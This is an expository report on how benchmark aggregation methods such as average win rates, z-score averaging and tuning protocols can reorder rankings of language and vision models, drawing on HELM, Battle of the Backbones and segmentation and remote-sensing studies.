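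New benchmarks still use the older method of mean win rates. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows HELM in using them to compare 20 language models on 12 behavioural-science tasks. Its measures include accuracies, errors in years of age and distances between distributions, which cannot be meaningfully averaged together.

### A reversal with three models

Suppose model A beats model B on tasks 1 to 3, and B beats A on tasks 4 and 5. With only these two models, A wins 60% of the comparisons and B wins 40%. Now add model C, which comes last on tasks 1 to 3 and between B and A on tasks 4 and 5.

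| Model | Share of rivals beaten, tasks 1 to 3 | Share of rivals beaten, tasks 4 and 5 | Average win rate | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 20% | – |

B now leads by 70% to 60%. No result of A or B has changed, and C is worse than B on every task.

A third model affects the gap between A and B only on tasks where it falls between them. If it falls below both or above both, it changes their win rates equally. With $M$ models and no ties, the gap is

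$$W_A-W_B = \frac{1}{M-1}\left[(W_{AB}-W_{BA})+\sum_{k}(a_k-b_k)\right]$$

where $a_k$ is the share of tasks on which model $k$ falls between the two with A ahead, and $b_k$ is the share on which it falls between them with B ahead. In the example, the direct comparison contributes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and model C contributes 0 − 0.4. The total of −0.2, divided by 2, gives B's lead of 10 points.

C comes immediately below B on every task, as a slightly worse copy of B would. A developer could therefore help a model by also submitting a smaller version of it. One such copy reverses any lead in which A beats B on fewer than two thirds of the tasks, and four copies reverse any lead below five sixths (own calculation). In fev-bench, winning about 60 of the 100 tasks is enough to show a clear difference between two models, but a single near-copy of the weaker model could still put it ahead by average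 win rate. (Near-copies have the opposite effect on win scores, where they can take first places from each other.)

### Reversals in published results

HELM Long Context tests 11 models on five tasks with very long inputs. The table shows the five models with the highest mean scores and their win rates against all ten other models. The win rates were calculated from the published scores, with a tie counted as half a win.

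| Model | Questions on short passages | Questions needing several passages | Multiple choice on a novel | Summary of a novel | Finding one of several similar texts | Mean score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 70% |
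| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 72% |

GPT-4.1 leads on both summaries, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick switch between second and fifth place. GPT-4.1 mini beats Palmyra X5 on three of the five tasks but has a lower average win rate. Their order on win rate depends on which other models are in the table. Without Meta's two Llama 4 models, GPT-4.1 mini would lead by 68.8% to 67.5% (own calculation).

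The table also illustrates Stanford's second objection. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini at summarising by 0.161 to 0.160, on a sample of 100 inputs. That difference of 0.001 counts as a full win, worth 2 points of average win rate, but contributes only 0.0002 to the difference in mean scores.

The choice of models in *BehaviorBench* also affects the gap between Centaur and Claude Opus 5, though not their order. One of its two leaderboards compares models by how closely the distribution of their predictions matches that of people's answers. Centaur, a model tuned on data from psychology experiments, is second there with a win rate of 76.6%, and Opus 5 is third with 70.5%. Four of the other models are versions of Socrates, which was tuned on social-science survey data. Centaur wins 33 of its 36 comparisons with them, while Opus 5 wins 26. Without the Socrates models, Centaur's lead would shrink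 from 6.1 points to 2.6 (own calculations).

*Beyond Arrow* reports reversals in HELM's results for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. It ranks the models separately by accuracy, response time and length of output, then averages the three ranks, so it combines measures rather than tasks. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third among 15 models. Adding a version of Llama 2, the least accurate of all, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

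### Arrow's theorem

Could a better way of combining ranks avoid this problem? The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are at least three candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with tasks as voters and models as candidates. In plain terms, the conditions are:

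- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher.
- No single task decides the ranking regardless of the others.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the average win rate violates it. Other rules violate other conditions. For instance, ranking all models by their results on task 1 satisfies independence but violates the condition that no single task may determine the ranking.

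Majority voting between pairs of models also satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* gives an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU:

| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no ranking can agree with all three results. A search over accuracy and efficiency measures found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

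The theorem concerns rules that must handle any combination of rankings, but real tasks and measures often agree or follow a pattern, so a given benchmark may not have this problem. For example, if models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side, majority voting produces a consistent ranking (with suitable treatment of ties). *Beyond Arrow* tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU and found that 1,426 of them (41%) had this pattern in all 57 subjects.

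Arrow's theorem does not apply to mean scores, because means use the size of the differences between models' scores. Adding a model leaves every other model's mean unchanged. However, means depend on the scale of each task's scores, the weakness that Zhang and Hardt examine.

### Measuring diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree, and how far changes that should not matter can alter the final ranking. They call the first quantity diversity. If $T_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over $R$ tasks and $\bar{T}$ is the average of these sums over the $M$ models, diversity is

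$$1-\frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{M}(T_i-\bar{T})^2}{R^2(M^3-M)}$$

Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the disagreements cancel out so that all models have the same rank total. In the three-model example, the rank totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, which gives a diversity of 0.72 (own calculation).

The second quantity, sensitivity, is based on the largest shift in rank that irrelevant changes can cause. For benchmarks that use ranks, the irrelevant change is adding weaker models. When Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models on HELM's accuracy leaderboard and then added models from the other four fifths, the order of the top models changed considerably.

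For benchmarks that average scores, they instead changed the tasks without changing the order of the models on each one. One way is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which brings the models' scores on that task closer together. In the first section's example, model B had the higher mean because it led by 20 points on task 5, while A led by one point on each of the other four. Randomising 85% of the answers on task 5 would reduce B's lead there to about 3 points, and A would then have the higher mean by 0.2 points (own calculation).

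Zhang and Hardt applied these measures to 11 rank-based benchmarks and seven score-based ones. The rank-based group includes three versions of HELM and seven of HEIM, its counterpart for models that generate images. The score-based group is mostly language benchmarks, such as MMLU and GLUE, but includes VTAB, a collection of image-recognition tasks for pretrained vision models. In both groups, more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Zhang and Hardt also compared them with two extremes: a constant benchmark, whose tasks all agree, and a random one. No existing benchmark was less sensitive than a straight line between these extremes would predict from its diversity, so a benchmark halfway between them in diversity was at least halfway between them in sensitivity.

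With average win rates, this trade-off arises because adding a model can reverse the order of two others only if tasks rank those two differently. If A beats B on every task, no third model can put B ahead. But a benchmark whose tasks all rank models the same way is effectively a single task repeated, so high sensitivity to added models is not always a sign of poor design.

The results also describe the worst case, in which someone searches for the most damaging changes. Adding weak models is realistic, because leaderboards do it all the time. Randomising most of a task's answers is harder to call irrelevant, because it makes the task much less informative. For score-based benchmarks, sensitivity mainly shows how much the ranking depends on each task's weight. Designers can check their own benchmarks with *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a free software package.

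### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest way to keep new entries from changing existing win rates is to calculate all win rates against a fixed set of reference models. But the choice of reference models can decide the ranking. If C were the only reference model in the example, B would score 100% and A 60%, although A beats B on most tasks. The set also becomes outdated once the best models beat every reference model on every task, because they all score 100%. Designers then have to choose a new set, which can change the order again.

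Another option is to report each pair of models separately, as in the grid that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend for classifiers. If A beats B on 60% of the tasks, adding other models to the grid doesn't change that figure. The grid is the best choice for someone deciding between two particular models. It is less convenient for a public leaderboard, because 20 models form 190 pairs, and cycles can make it impossible to rank the models from the results.

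The third remedy, which Stanford chose, is to average scores on a common scale. Its drawback is that tasks with widely spread scores count for more. In HELM Long Context, scores range from 0.35 to 0.70 for questions that require several passages, and from 0.110 to 0.176 for summaries. The first task can separate two models' means by up to 0.07, the second by up to 0.013 (own calculation). In the first results of HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a mean of 0.679 against 0.674, mainly because of its high score on competition mathematics. Other models came first on the remaining four tasks, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two.

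For a general leaderboard, a mean score is still preferable to an average win rate if the measures are comparable, as accuracies are. If they are not, a skill score with a fixed baseline, as in fev-bench, offers similar protection against reordering when a model is added. Both lose this protection if designers set the scale from the models in the table, for instance by giving the best model on each task a 1 and the worst a 0, because adding a model worse than all the others would then change the others' scores.

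## Averaging standardised scores in Battle of the Backbones

Averaging scores across tasks requires a common scale, and one way to create it is to measure each score against the average of all the models in the table. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare publicly available vision backbones in more than 1,500 training runs. The backbones date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest, but the published scores are detailed enough to show how this kind of averaging works.

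### Backbones and tasks

The backbones have two main kinds of architecture. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. SwinV2 is a transformer that computes these relations within local windows.

The backbones also differ in their pretraining. Supervised ones learned to classify labelled images from ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) or ImageNet-21k (over 14 million). Self-supervised ones learned without labels. For example, DINO, MoCo v3 and VICReg learned to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. CLIP learned from images with captions, MiDaS learned from images with depth measurements, and Stable Diffusion learned to generate images. To match ordinary users' budgets, Goldblum and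 colleagues left out every backbone larger than ConvNeXt-Base except Stable Diffusion.

Battle of the Backbones uses six types of task. Classification uses six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. Detection (drawing boxes around objects) and segmentation (tracing their outlines) both use the COCO dataset. Retrieval (finding matching images) uses eight collections. The last two types are classification and detection on shifted data, such as real photographs after training on synthetic ones. Most of the classification and detection tests include both full-model and head-only tuning, while retrieval uses the pretrained features without tuning.

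### From scores to z-scores

Accuracy in classification and average precision in detection are different quantities, so Goldblum and colleagues converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all the backbones in that setting:

$$z_{sj} = \frac{x_{sj}-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $x_{sj}$ is the score of backbone $j$ in setting $s$, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in that setting. Battle of the Backbones then combined the z-scores across settings into what it calls a coarse ranking.

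One test of shifted data trains a detector on video-game street scenes and measures how well it finds cars in real ones. With full-model tuning, the 20 pretrained backbones have a mean score of 45.5 and a standard deviation of 6.7. ConvNeXt-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-1k, scored 55.5, so its z-score is (55.5 − 45.5)/6.7, or about 1.49. With frozen backbones, the mean is 40.2 and the standard deviation is 13.9. The table shows the three highest average z-scores (own calculations).

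| Backbone | Full-model score | z | Frozen score | z | Mean score | Mean z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base (1k) | 55.5 | 1.49 | 52.1 | 0.86 | 53.80 | 1.18 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (1k) | 54.5 | 1.34 | 50.3 | 0.73 | 52.40 | 1.04 |
| ConvNeXt-Base (21k) | 52.4 | 1.03 | 53.9 | 0.99 | 53.15 | 1.01 |

This is also the published order for the task. A plain average would put ConvNeXt-Base (21k) second instead of third, because it beats ConvNeXt-Tiny by 3.6 points with frozen backbones and trails it by only 2.1 points with full-model tuning. But the frozen scores are twice as spread out, so standardising makes each point there count for half as much.

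More generally, the mean $\mu_s$ cancels when two backbones are compared. Over $S$ settings, the difference in their average z-scores is

$$\bar z_A-\bar z_B = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{x_{sA}-x_{sB}}{\sigma_s}$$

Averaging z-scores therefore gives the same ranking as a weighted average of the raw scores, with more weight on settings where the backbones perform alike. With full-model tuning, the backbones' scores have a standard deviation of 0.63 points on CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset, and 9.5 on Aircraft, where the task is to identify an aeroplane's model. A one-point lead on CheXpert therefore counts as much as a 15-point lead on Aircraft (own calculation). This weighting makes sense if a point is harder to gain on CheXpert, but not if the small differences there are mostly noise.

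### How weak entrants change the scale

Because the standard deviation depends on every model in the table, adding a model can reorder the others. In the car detection test, Goldblum and colleagues also trained eight networks from random weights, with scores as low as 8.7. Including these in the calculation for full-model tuning would raise the standard deviation from 6.7 to 11.8. ConvNeXt-Base (21k) would then overtake ConvNeXt-Tiny, with an average z-score of 1.01 against 0.97 (own calculation).

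One very weak backbone can have a similar effect. On CopyDays, a retrieval dataset of holiday photographs, MAE scored far below the other five versions of ViT-Base. The z-scores below are calculated from these six backbones alone.

| Pretraining of ViT-Base | Score | z with MAE | z without MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.8 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| DINO | 86.2 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MoCo v3 | 84.8 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
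| Supervised (21k) | 83.7 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Supervised (1k) | 77.7 | −0.04 | −1.77 |
| MAE | 48.1 | −2.17 | – |

The supervised ImageNet-1k backbone looks average with MAE in the table, 0.80 standard deviations behind CLIP, but is 3.01 behind when MAE is removed. Including MAE shrinks the differences among the other five backbones' standardised scores so much that CopyDays would have little influence on their order in an average over several tasks.

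The effect is smaller with more backbones, but it can still matter. Under full-model tuning on COCO, the VICReg version of ResNet-50 scored 38.2, the lowest of the 21 pretrained backbones. It scored 44.1 when frozen, and a ResNet-50 trained from random weights scored 41.3, so the low result probably reflects poor training settings. Removing that result would make every gap among the other 20 backbones 37% larger in z-scores (own calculation). A fixed baseline, as in a skill score, would prevent one bad run from changing the scale for the other backbones.

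### Which backbones won

The published ranking has the same three backbones at the top overall as in retrieval and shifted classification.

| Task type | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | SwinV2-Base | CLIP ViT-Base | ConvNeXt-Base (21k) |
| Detection | ConvNeXt-Base (21k) | SwinV2-Base | ConvNeXt-Base (1k) |
| Segmentation | ConvNeXt-Base (21k) | SwinV2-Base | ConvNeXt-Base (1k) |
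| Retrieval | ConvNeXt-Base (21k) | SwinV2-Base | CLIP ViT-Base |
| Shifted classification | ConvNeXt-Base (21k) | SwinV2-Base | CLIP ViT-Base |
| Shifted detection | ConvNeXt-Base (1k) | ConvNeXt-Tiny (1k) | ConvNeXt-Base (21k) |
| Overall | ConvNeXt-Base (21k) | SwinV2-Base | CLIP ViT-Base |

ConvNeXt-Base (21k) is a convincing winner among these backbones because it ranks first on four of the six types of task and in the top three on the other two. However, detection and segmentation are nearly a single result, since the same trained system produces both the boxes and the outlines.

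CLIP's third place depends much more on the average. CLIP was a good choice for classification and retrieval, but a bad one for detection with a frozen backbone. In that setting, its COCO score of 21.9 was the lowest of all 21 pretrained backbones and 2.4 standard deviations below the mean (own calculation). With full-model tuning it came ninth. Supervised ViT-Base (21k) was close behind CLIP overall, so a different mix of tasks could easily change which backbone comes third.

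Among backbones with fewer than 30 million parameters, ConvNeXt-Tiny came first, followed by SwinV2-Tiny and the DINO version of ViT-Small. Goldblum and colleagues also ranked three very light networks for use on phones and similar devices. EfficientNet-B0 was the best of these overall and ResNet-18 the worst, but ResNet-18 was the best of the three at detection and segmentation, so someone who used the overall ranking to choose one for a detector would choose the wrong network.

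### Supervised against self-supervised pretraining

Supervised backbones took most of the top places, but the best of them were trained on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times the size of the dataset used to train most of the self-supervised ones. To allow for this, Goldblum and colleagues averaged the z-scores of the three best backbones in each group.

| Task type | Self-supervised, including CLIP | Supervised (1k) | Supervised (21k) |
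|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Detection | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| Segmentation | 0.31 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Retrieval | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.71 |
| Shifted classification | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.27 |
| Shifted detection | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Battle of the Backbones concludes that self-supervised models outperform supervised ones trained on datasets of the same size. In this table, that holds for classification, retrieval and shifted classification, but not for the other three types of task. The groups are also not well matched. The self-supervised group includes CLIP, whose ViT-Base version learned from more than two billion captioned images. In detection, the supervised group includes ConvNeXt and SwinV2 backbones, while the self-supervised backbones are all ResNets or plain ViTs.

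A stricter comparison uses only versions of ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so the architecture and the pretraining images are the same. These are some of the published scores.

| Task | Supervised | MoCo v3 | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, full-model tuning | 62.0 | 71.6 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| COCO detection, full-model tuning | 49.4 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| COCO detection, frozen | 34.1 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 35.6 |
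| Car detection on shifted data, full-model tuning | 38.2 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 44.2 |
| Object classification, synthetic to real | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.0 | 48.9 |
| CopyDays retrieval | 77.7 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 48.1 |

DINO beats supervised pretraining on five of these six tasks, though by only 0.1 points on one, and MAE beats supervised pretraining on all four of the Aircraft and detection tasks. The supervised group's advantage in detection therefore probably comes from its better architectures. The result does not hold for every architecture, since supervised pretraining beats DINO on COCO by 46.6 to 45.4 with ResNet-50 and full-model tuning.

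MAE's results also show why "self-supervised" is too broad a category to recommend. MAE was the best version of ViT-Base for COCO detection with full-model tuning and by far the worst for retrieval without tuning.

### Newer backbones

Goldblum and colleagues warned that transformers might overtake convolutional networks at larger sizes, because transformers' z-scores rose more steeply with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The leading general backbones in 2025 and 2026 are large vision transformers. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a self-supervised model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. A linear classifier on its frozen features reached 88.4% on ImageNet, while SwinV2-Base, the best of the 2023 backbones, reached 87.1% with full-model tuning.

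*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) compares DINOv3 with LingBot-Vision, a newer self-supervised model, and several other models, all with frozen backbones and linear heads. The segmentation columns show percentage overlap with the correct regions, and the depth columns show errors, so lower is better for depth.

| Backbone | Parameters | Segmentation: ADE20K | Segmentation: Cityscapes | Segmentation: VOC | Depth: NYUv2 | Depth: KITTI | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
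|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 55.9 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 0.309 | 2.346 | 87.9 |
| LingBot-Vision | 1.1 billion | 53.5 | 79.6 | 87.5 | 0.296 | 2.552 | 86.3 |
| DINOv2 | 1 billion | 49.5 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 0.372 | 2.624 | 87.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 billion | 42.7 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 0.494 | 3.273 | 87.3 |

DINOv3 leads on four of the six measures, and LingBot-Vision, with about a seventh of the parameters, leads on the other two. V-JEPA 2.1, which was pretrained on video, came second on both depth tasks. SigLIP 2, Google's successor to CLIP-style models, is far behind on segmentation and depth but nearly level on ImageNet. In the *DINOv3* paper, SigLIP 2 (89.1%) and Meta's Perception Encoder (89.3%), which also learned from images with text, both scored higher than DINOv3 on ImageNet. The order may differ because the two papers used different image resolutions. DINOv3 has a much larger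 lead in retrieval. On a hard set of Oxford landmarks, it scored 60.7, against 32.7 for Perception Encoder and 25.1 for SigLIP 2.

Neither paper combines these types of task into one score, and separate scores suit backbones with such different strengths. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 as specialists. Developers often use SigLIP 2 in models that answer questions about images, because its features match text well. DINOv3 is better at locating things but weaker at reading text in images. A single backbone can gain both strengths by training to imitate several others, and *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) attributes part of its model's improvement over earlier versions to DINOv3.

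Other recent papers do summarise their results, but in different ways. *TIPSv2* (2026) reports that its model, which also learned from images and text, beats the ViT-Large version of DINOv3 on four of six evaluations. Four wins are too few to show a general advantage, since two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 69% of the time (own calculation). *IRIS* (2026) scores the worst of six frozen backbones 0 and the best 1 on each task, then averages the scores over nine tasks. The result is a relative ranking, which *IRIS* warns may change with other tasks or model sizes.

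This 0-to-1 scale is even more sensitive to weak models than z-scores are. On CopyDays, the supervised ImageNet-1k version of ViT-Base would score 0.73 if the table includes MAE and 0 if it doesn't (own calculation).

### Do good backbones do well at everything?

Goldblum and colleagues found that performance was strongly correlated across types of task, with Spearman correlations typically above 0.8. They took this as support for general-purpose backbones. Retrieval was an exception. Its correlation with classification was 0.49, but this rose to 0.8 when backbones from two kinds of pretraining, MAE and MiDaS, were excluded.

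The correlation seems to be weaker among newer backbones. *DINOv3* reports that performance on dense tasks such as segmentation fell during long training runs while classification continued to improve, and that the model needed an extra training objective to prevent this. Across the seven backbones for which it gives both results, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and segmentation on ADE20K is about −0.25 (own calculation), though seven are too few for a precise estimate. One explanation is that many of the backbones in 2023 differed mainly in size and amount of data, which help with most tasks, whereas the newer ones are all large, so differences in what they learned to do matter more.

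Classification scores are also only a moderate guide to how well a backbone works inside a larger system. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained all 210 combinations of 70 vision backbones and three language models. They scored each combination by its plain average over 11 benchmarks, such as answering questions about images and reading text in them. The backbone's linear probing score had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.59 with that average, depending on the language model. A measure of how closely the backbone's features matched the language model's had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.90. Some earlier measures of this kind had worked well on smaller sets of backbones, but became much less accurate as Yang and colleagues added more varied ones.

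For robots, standard vision scores may be less useful still. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) compared published scores on ten vision measures with how often robots succeeded at manipulation tasks when using the same frozen backbones. None of the correlations was significant on either of two sets of tasks. For ImageNet scores with a linear classifier, for instance, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.38. But with nine backbones, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

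## How the tuning protocol changes the ranking of vision models

*Battle of the Backbones* averaged results from frozen and fully tuned backbones, which hides cases where the models rank differently under the two tuning strategies. *How to Benchmark Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation?* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) measured how much the tuning strategy and several other settings affect a ranking on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road or sky.

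### Changing one setting at a time

Kerssies and colleagues compared ten pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv2, MAE and SAM, a Meta model pretrained to outline objects. In the default setup, they used each model's base size (ViT-B, about 86 million parameters), image patches of 16 × 16 pixels and a linear output layer. They tuned the full model on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. They scored the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap divided by the total area they cover, calculated for each class and then averaged.

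They then changed one setting, ranked the models again, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. This measure looks at every pair of models. If $D$ pairs out of $n(n-1)/2$ swap order and there are no ties,

$$\tau = 1-\frac{4D}{n(n-1)}$$

The value of $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Ten models form 45 pairs, so each published $\tau$ corresponds to a specific number of pairs that swapped order (own calculation).

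| Change | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs that swapped, of 45 | Training time (default = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the backbone | 0.47 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Replace the linear layer with Mask2Former | 0.87 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Use the larger ViT-L models | 0.87 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Use 8 × 8 patches | 0.78 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Train and test on PASCAL VOC | 0.78 | 5 | – |
| Train and test on Cityscapes | 0.56 | 10 | – |
| Train on GTA V, test on Cityscapes | 0.73 | 6 | – |

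(The last row uses the Cityscapes ranking for comparison, and the others use the default.)

Freezing the backbone changed the ranking most. It lowered every model's score, but by widely varying amounts. Switching to Mask2Former, a much larger output network, raised every score but hardly changed the ranking, and the models that swapped places were separated by small margins. Kendall's $\tau$, like a win rate, counts a swap the same however small the margin.

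The choice of dataset mattered almost as much as freezing. DINOv2 and SAM ranked higher on Cityscapes, a dataset of detailed street scenes, than on the other datasets. Kerssies and colleagues suggest this is because both models learned from high-resolution images with an objective that applies to small patches. But SAM fell from fifth to ninth when the training images came from the video game GTA V and the test images from real streets.

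For future benchmarks, Kerssies and colleagues recommend the default setup but with several datasets, plus a test on shifted data if the model has to work in new conditions. They advise against linear probing. One training run in the default setup takes about five hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Combining Mask2Former, ViT-L and small patches would take more than 13 times as long.

The weakness of this recommendation is that the default stands in for a combination of changes that nobody tested. Each of the three compute-heavy changes keeps most of the order when made alone. If they swapped different pairs and their effects added up, 11 pairs would change order and $\tau$ would be 0.51, almost as low as for freezing (own calculation). Kerssies and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study interactions, because doing so would have required too many experiments. Some broader conclusions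 are safer than the exact order, such as the finding that EVA-02, EVA-02-CLIP, DINOv2 and BEiT-3 were the strongest models across the experiments as a whole.

### Do frozen features predict the tuned ranking?

With only ten models, a $\tau$ of 0.47 has a p-value of about 0.07 (own calculation), so this study alone leaves open whether the frozen ranking predicts the tuned one. Several newer studies have tested this on satellite images, where both specialised foundation models and general vision models are used.

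*Cryo-Bench* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 foundation models on six mapping tasks covering ice, glacial lakes and glacier debris. It also included two networks trained from scratch. The Spearman correlation between the frozen and fully tuned rankings of all 15 was only 0.30. RemoteCLIP, a model pretrained on satellite images with captions, fell from third to last. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that frozen results are a poor guide to tuned ones.

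However, that comparison used the same learning rate, $10^{-4}$, for every model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a rate that is too high can destroy what a model learned in pretraining. Kaushik and colleagues also tried four rates for each model on each task and chose the best using validation data, labelled examples kept apart from the training and test data. The table shows the average mIoU of six foundation models. The last row, calculated for this report, covers all 13.

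| Model | Frozen | Tuned, same rate for all | Tuned, rate chosen for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraMind | 67.9 | 67.7 | 70.9 |
| RemoteCLIP | 67.8 | 53.4 | 68.0 |
| GFM-Swin | 66.5 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Scale-MAE | 65.8 | 61.9 | 69.3 |
| CROMA | 62.6 | 60.6 | 68.7 |
| SatlasNet | 58.7 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Rank correlation with frozen | – | 0.19 | 0.92 |

Once each model has a suitable learning rate, the frozen ranking predicts the tuned ranking very well. Most of the disagreement in the first comparison therefore came from the learning rate. On mapping glacier edges, RemoteCLIP scored 56.6 when frozen, 25.3 when tuned at the common rate, and 58.9 when tuned at a tenth of that rate. Kerssies and colleagues did not search for the best settings either, so some of their 12 swaps may also be due to unsuitable settings.

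The type of output network probably matters too. Kaushik and colleagues trained UPerNet, a sizeable segmentation network, on top of the frozen backbone. It can make up for some weaknesses in the features, which a linear layer can't do much. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) also used UPerNet in *geo-eval-harness* and found a $\tau$ of 0.69 between the frozen and fully tuned rankings of ten models. This is equivalent to 7 swapped pairs (own calculation), compared with 12 in the study with a linear layer. In the sea-ice results in *Now We Know?* (2026), TerraMind scored 0.092 mIoU with a linear layer on a frozen backbone, close to random guessing, and 0.558 with full-model tuning.

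On other tasks, tuning the backbone makes hardly any difference. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026) compared how well frozen and fully tuned models find farm fields in satellite images, using ten matched seeds per comparison. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random field pixel a higher score than a random pixel from elsewhere. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely within 0.02 of zero. Such intervals are evidence of practical equivalence, which the random-weights study of time-series models lacked. In Kenya, though, full-model tuning was better for both foundation models.

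There is good evidence for using frozen tests in image classification. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 self-supervised models on ImageNet in several ways and checked how well each ranking predicted results on 11 other datasets. Linear probing was the best predictor on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85. It predicted fully tuned results on the other datasets better than tuning the full model on all the ImageNet labels did, but tuning the full model on only 10% of the labels predicted those results best. Marks and colleagues suggest this is because most of the other datasets are small, so the number of training steps is similar.

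Tuned rankings are harder to predict without training an output layer. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) proposes InsightRank, which compares models using statistics of their frozen features. Across nine tasks on medical scans, the average $\tau$ between its rankings and the tuned rankings was 0.43. If there were few ties, InsightRank ordered about 72% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing (own calculation).

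These studies support using frozen backbones to draw up a shortlist, especially for classification or with a capable output network, but not to choose between the last few candidates if the final system will use full-model tuning. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 19 satellite and aerial datasets, found that freezing changed the ranking substantially, and it keeps a separate leaderboard for frozen models. The same caution applies to the pulse-signal models that Kataria and colleagues compared, where GPT-PPG won two of the six classification tasks with a frozen backbone and none with full-model tuning.

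### One recipe for all, or a search for each model

The learning-rate results raise the broader question of whether it is fair to give every model the same training recipe. Doing so saves compute, but the recipe may suit some models better than others.

*Which Backbone to Use* (Jeevan and Sethi, 2024) used one recipe to tune 11 small backbones on 20 image datasets, ranging from dog breeds to galaxies. ConvNeXt-Tiny did best overall. The two transformers, Swin-Tiny and SwinV2-Tiny, did poorly on most datasets, and the paper recommends avoiding such models when there is little training data.

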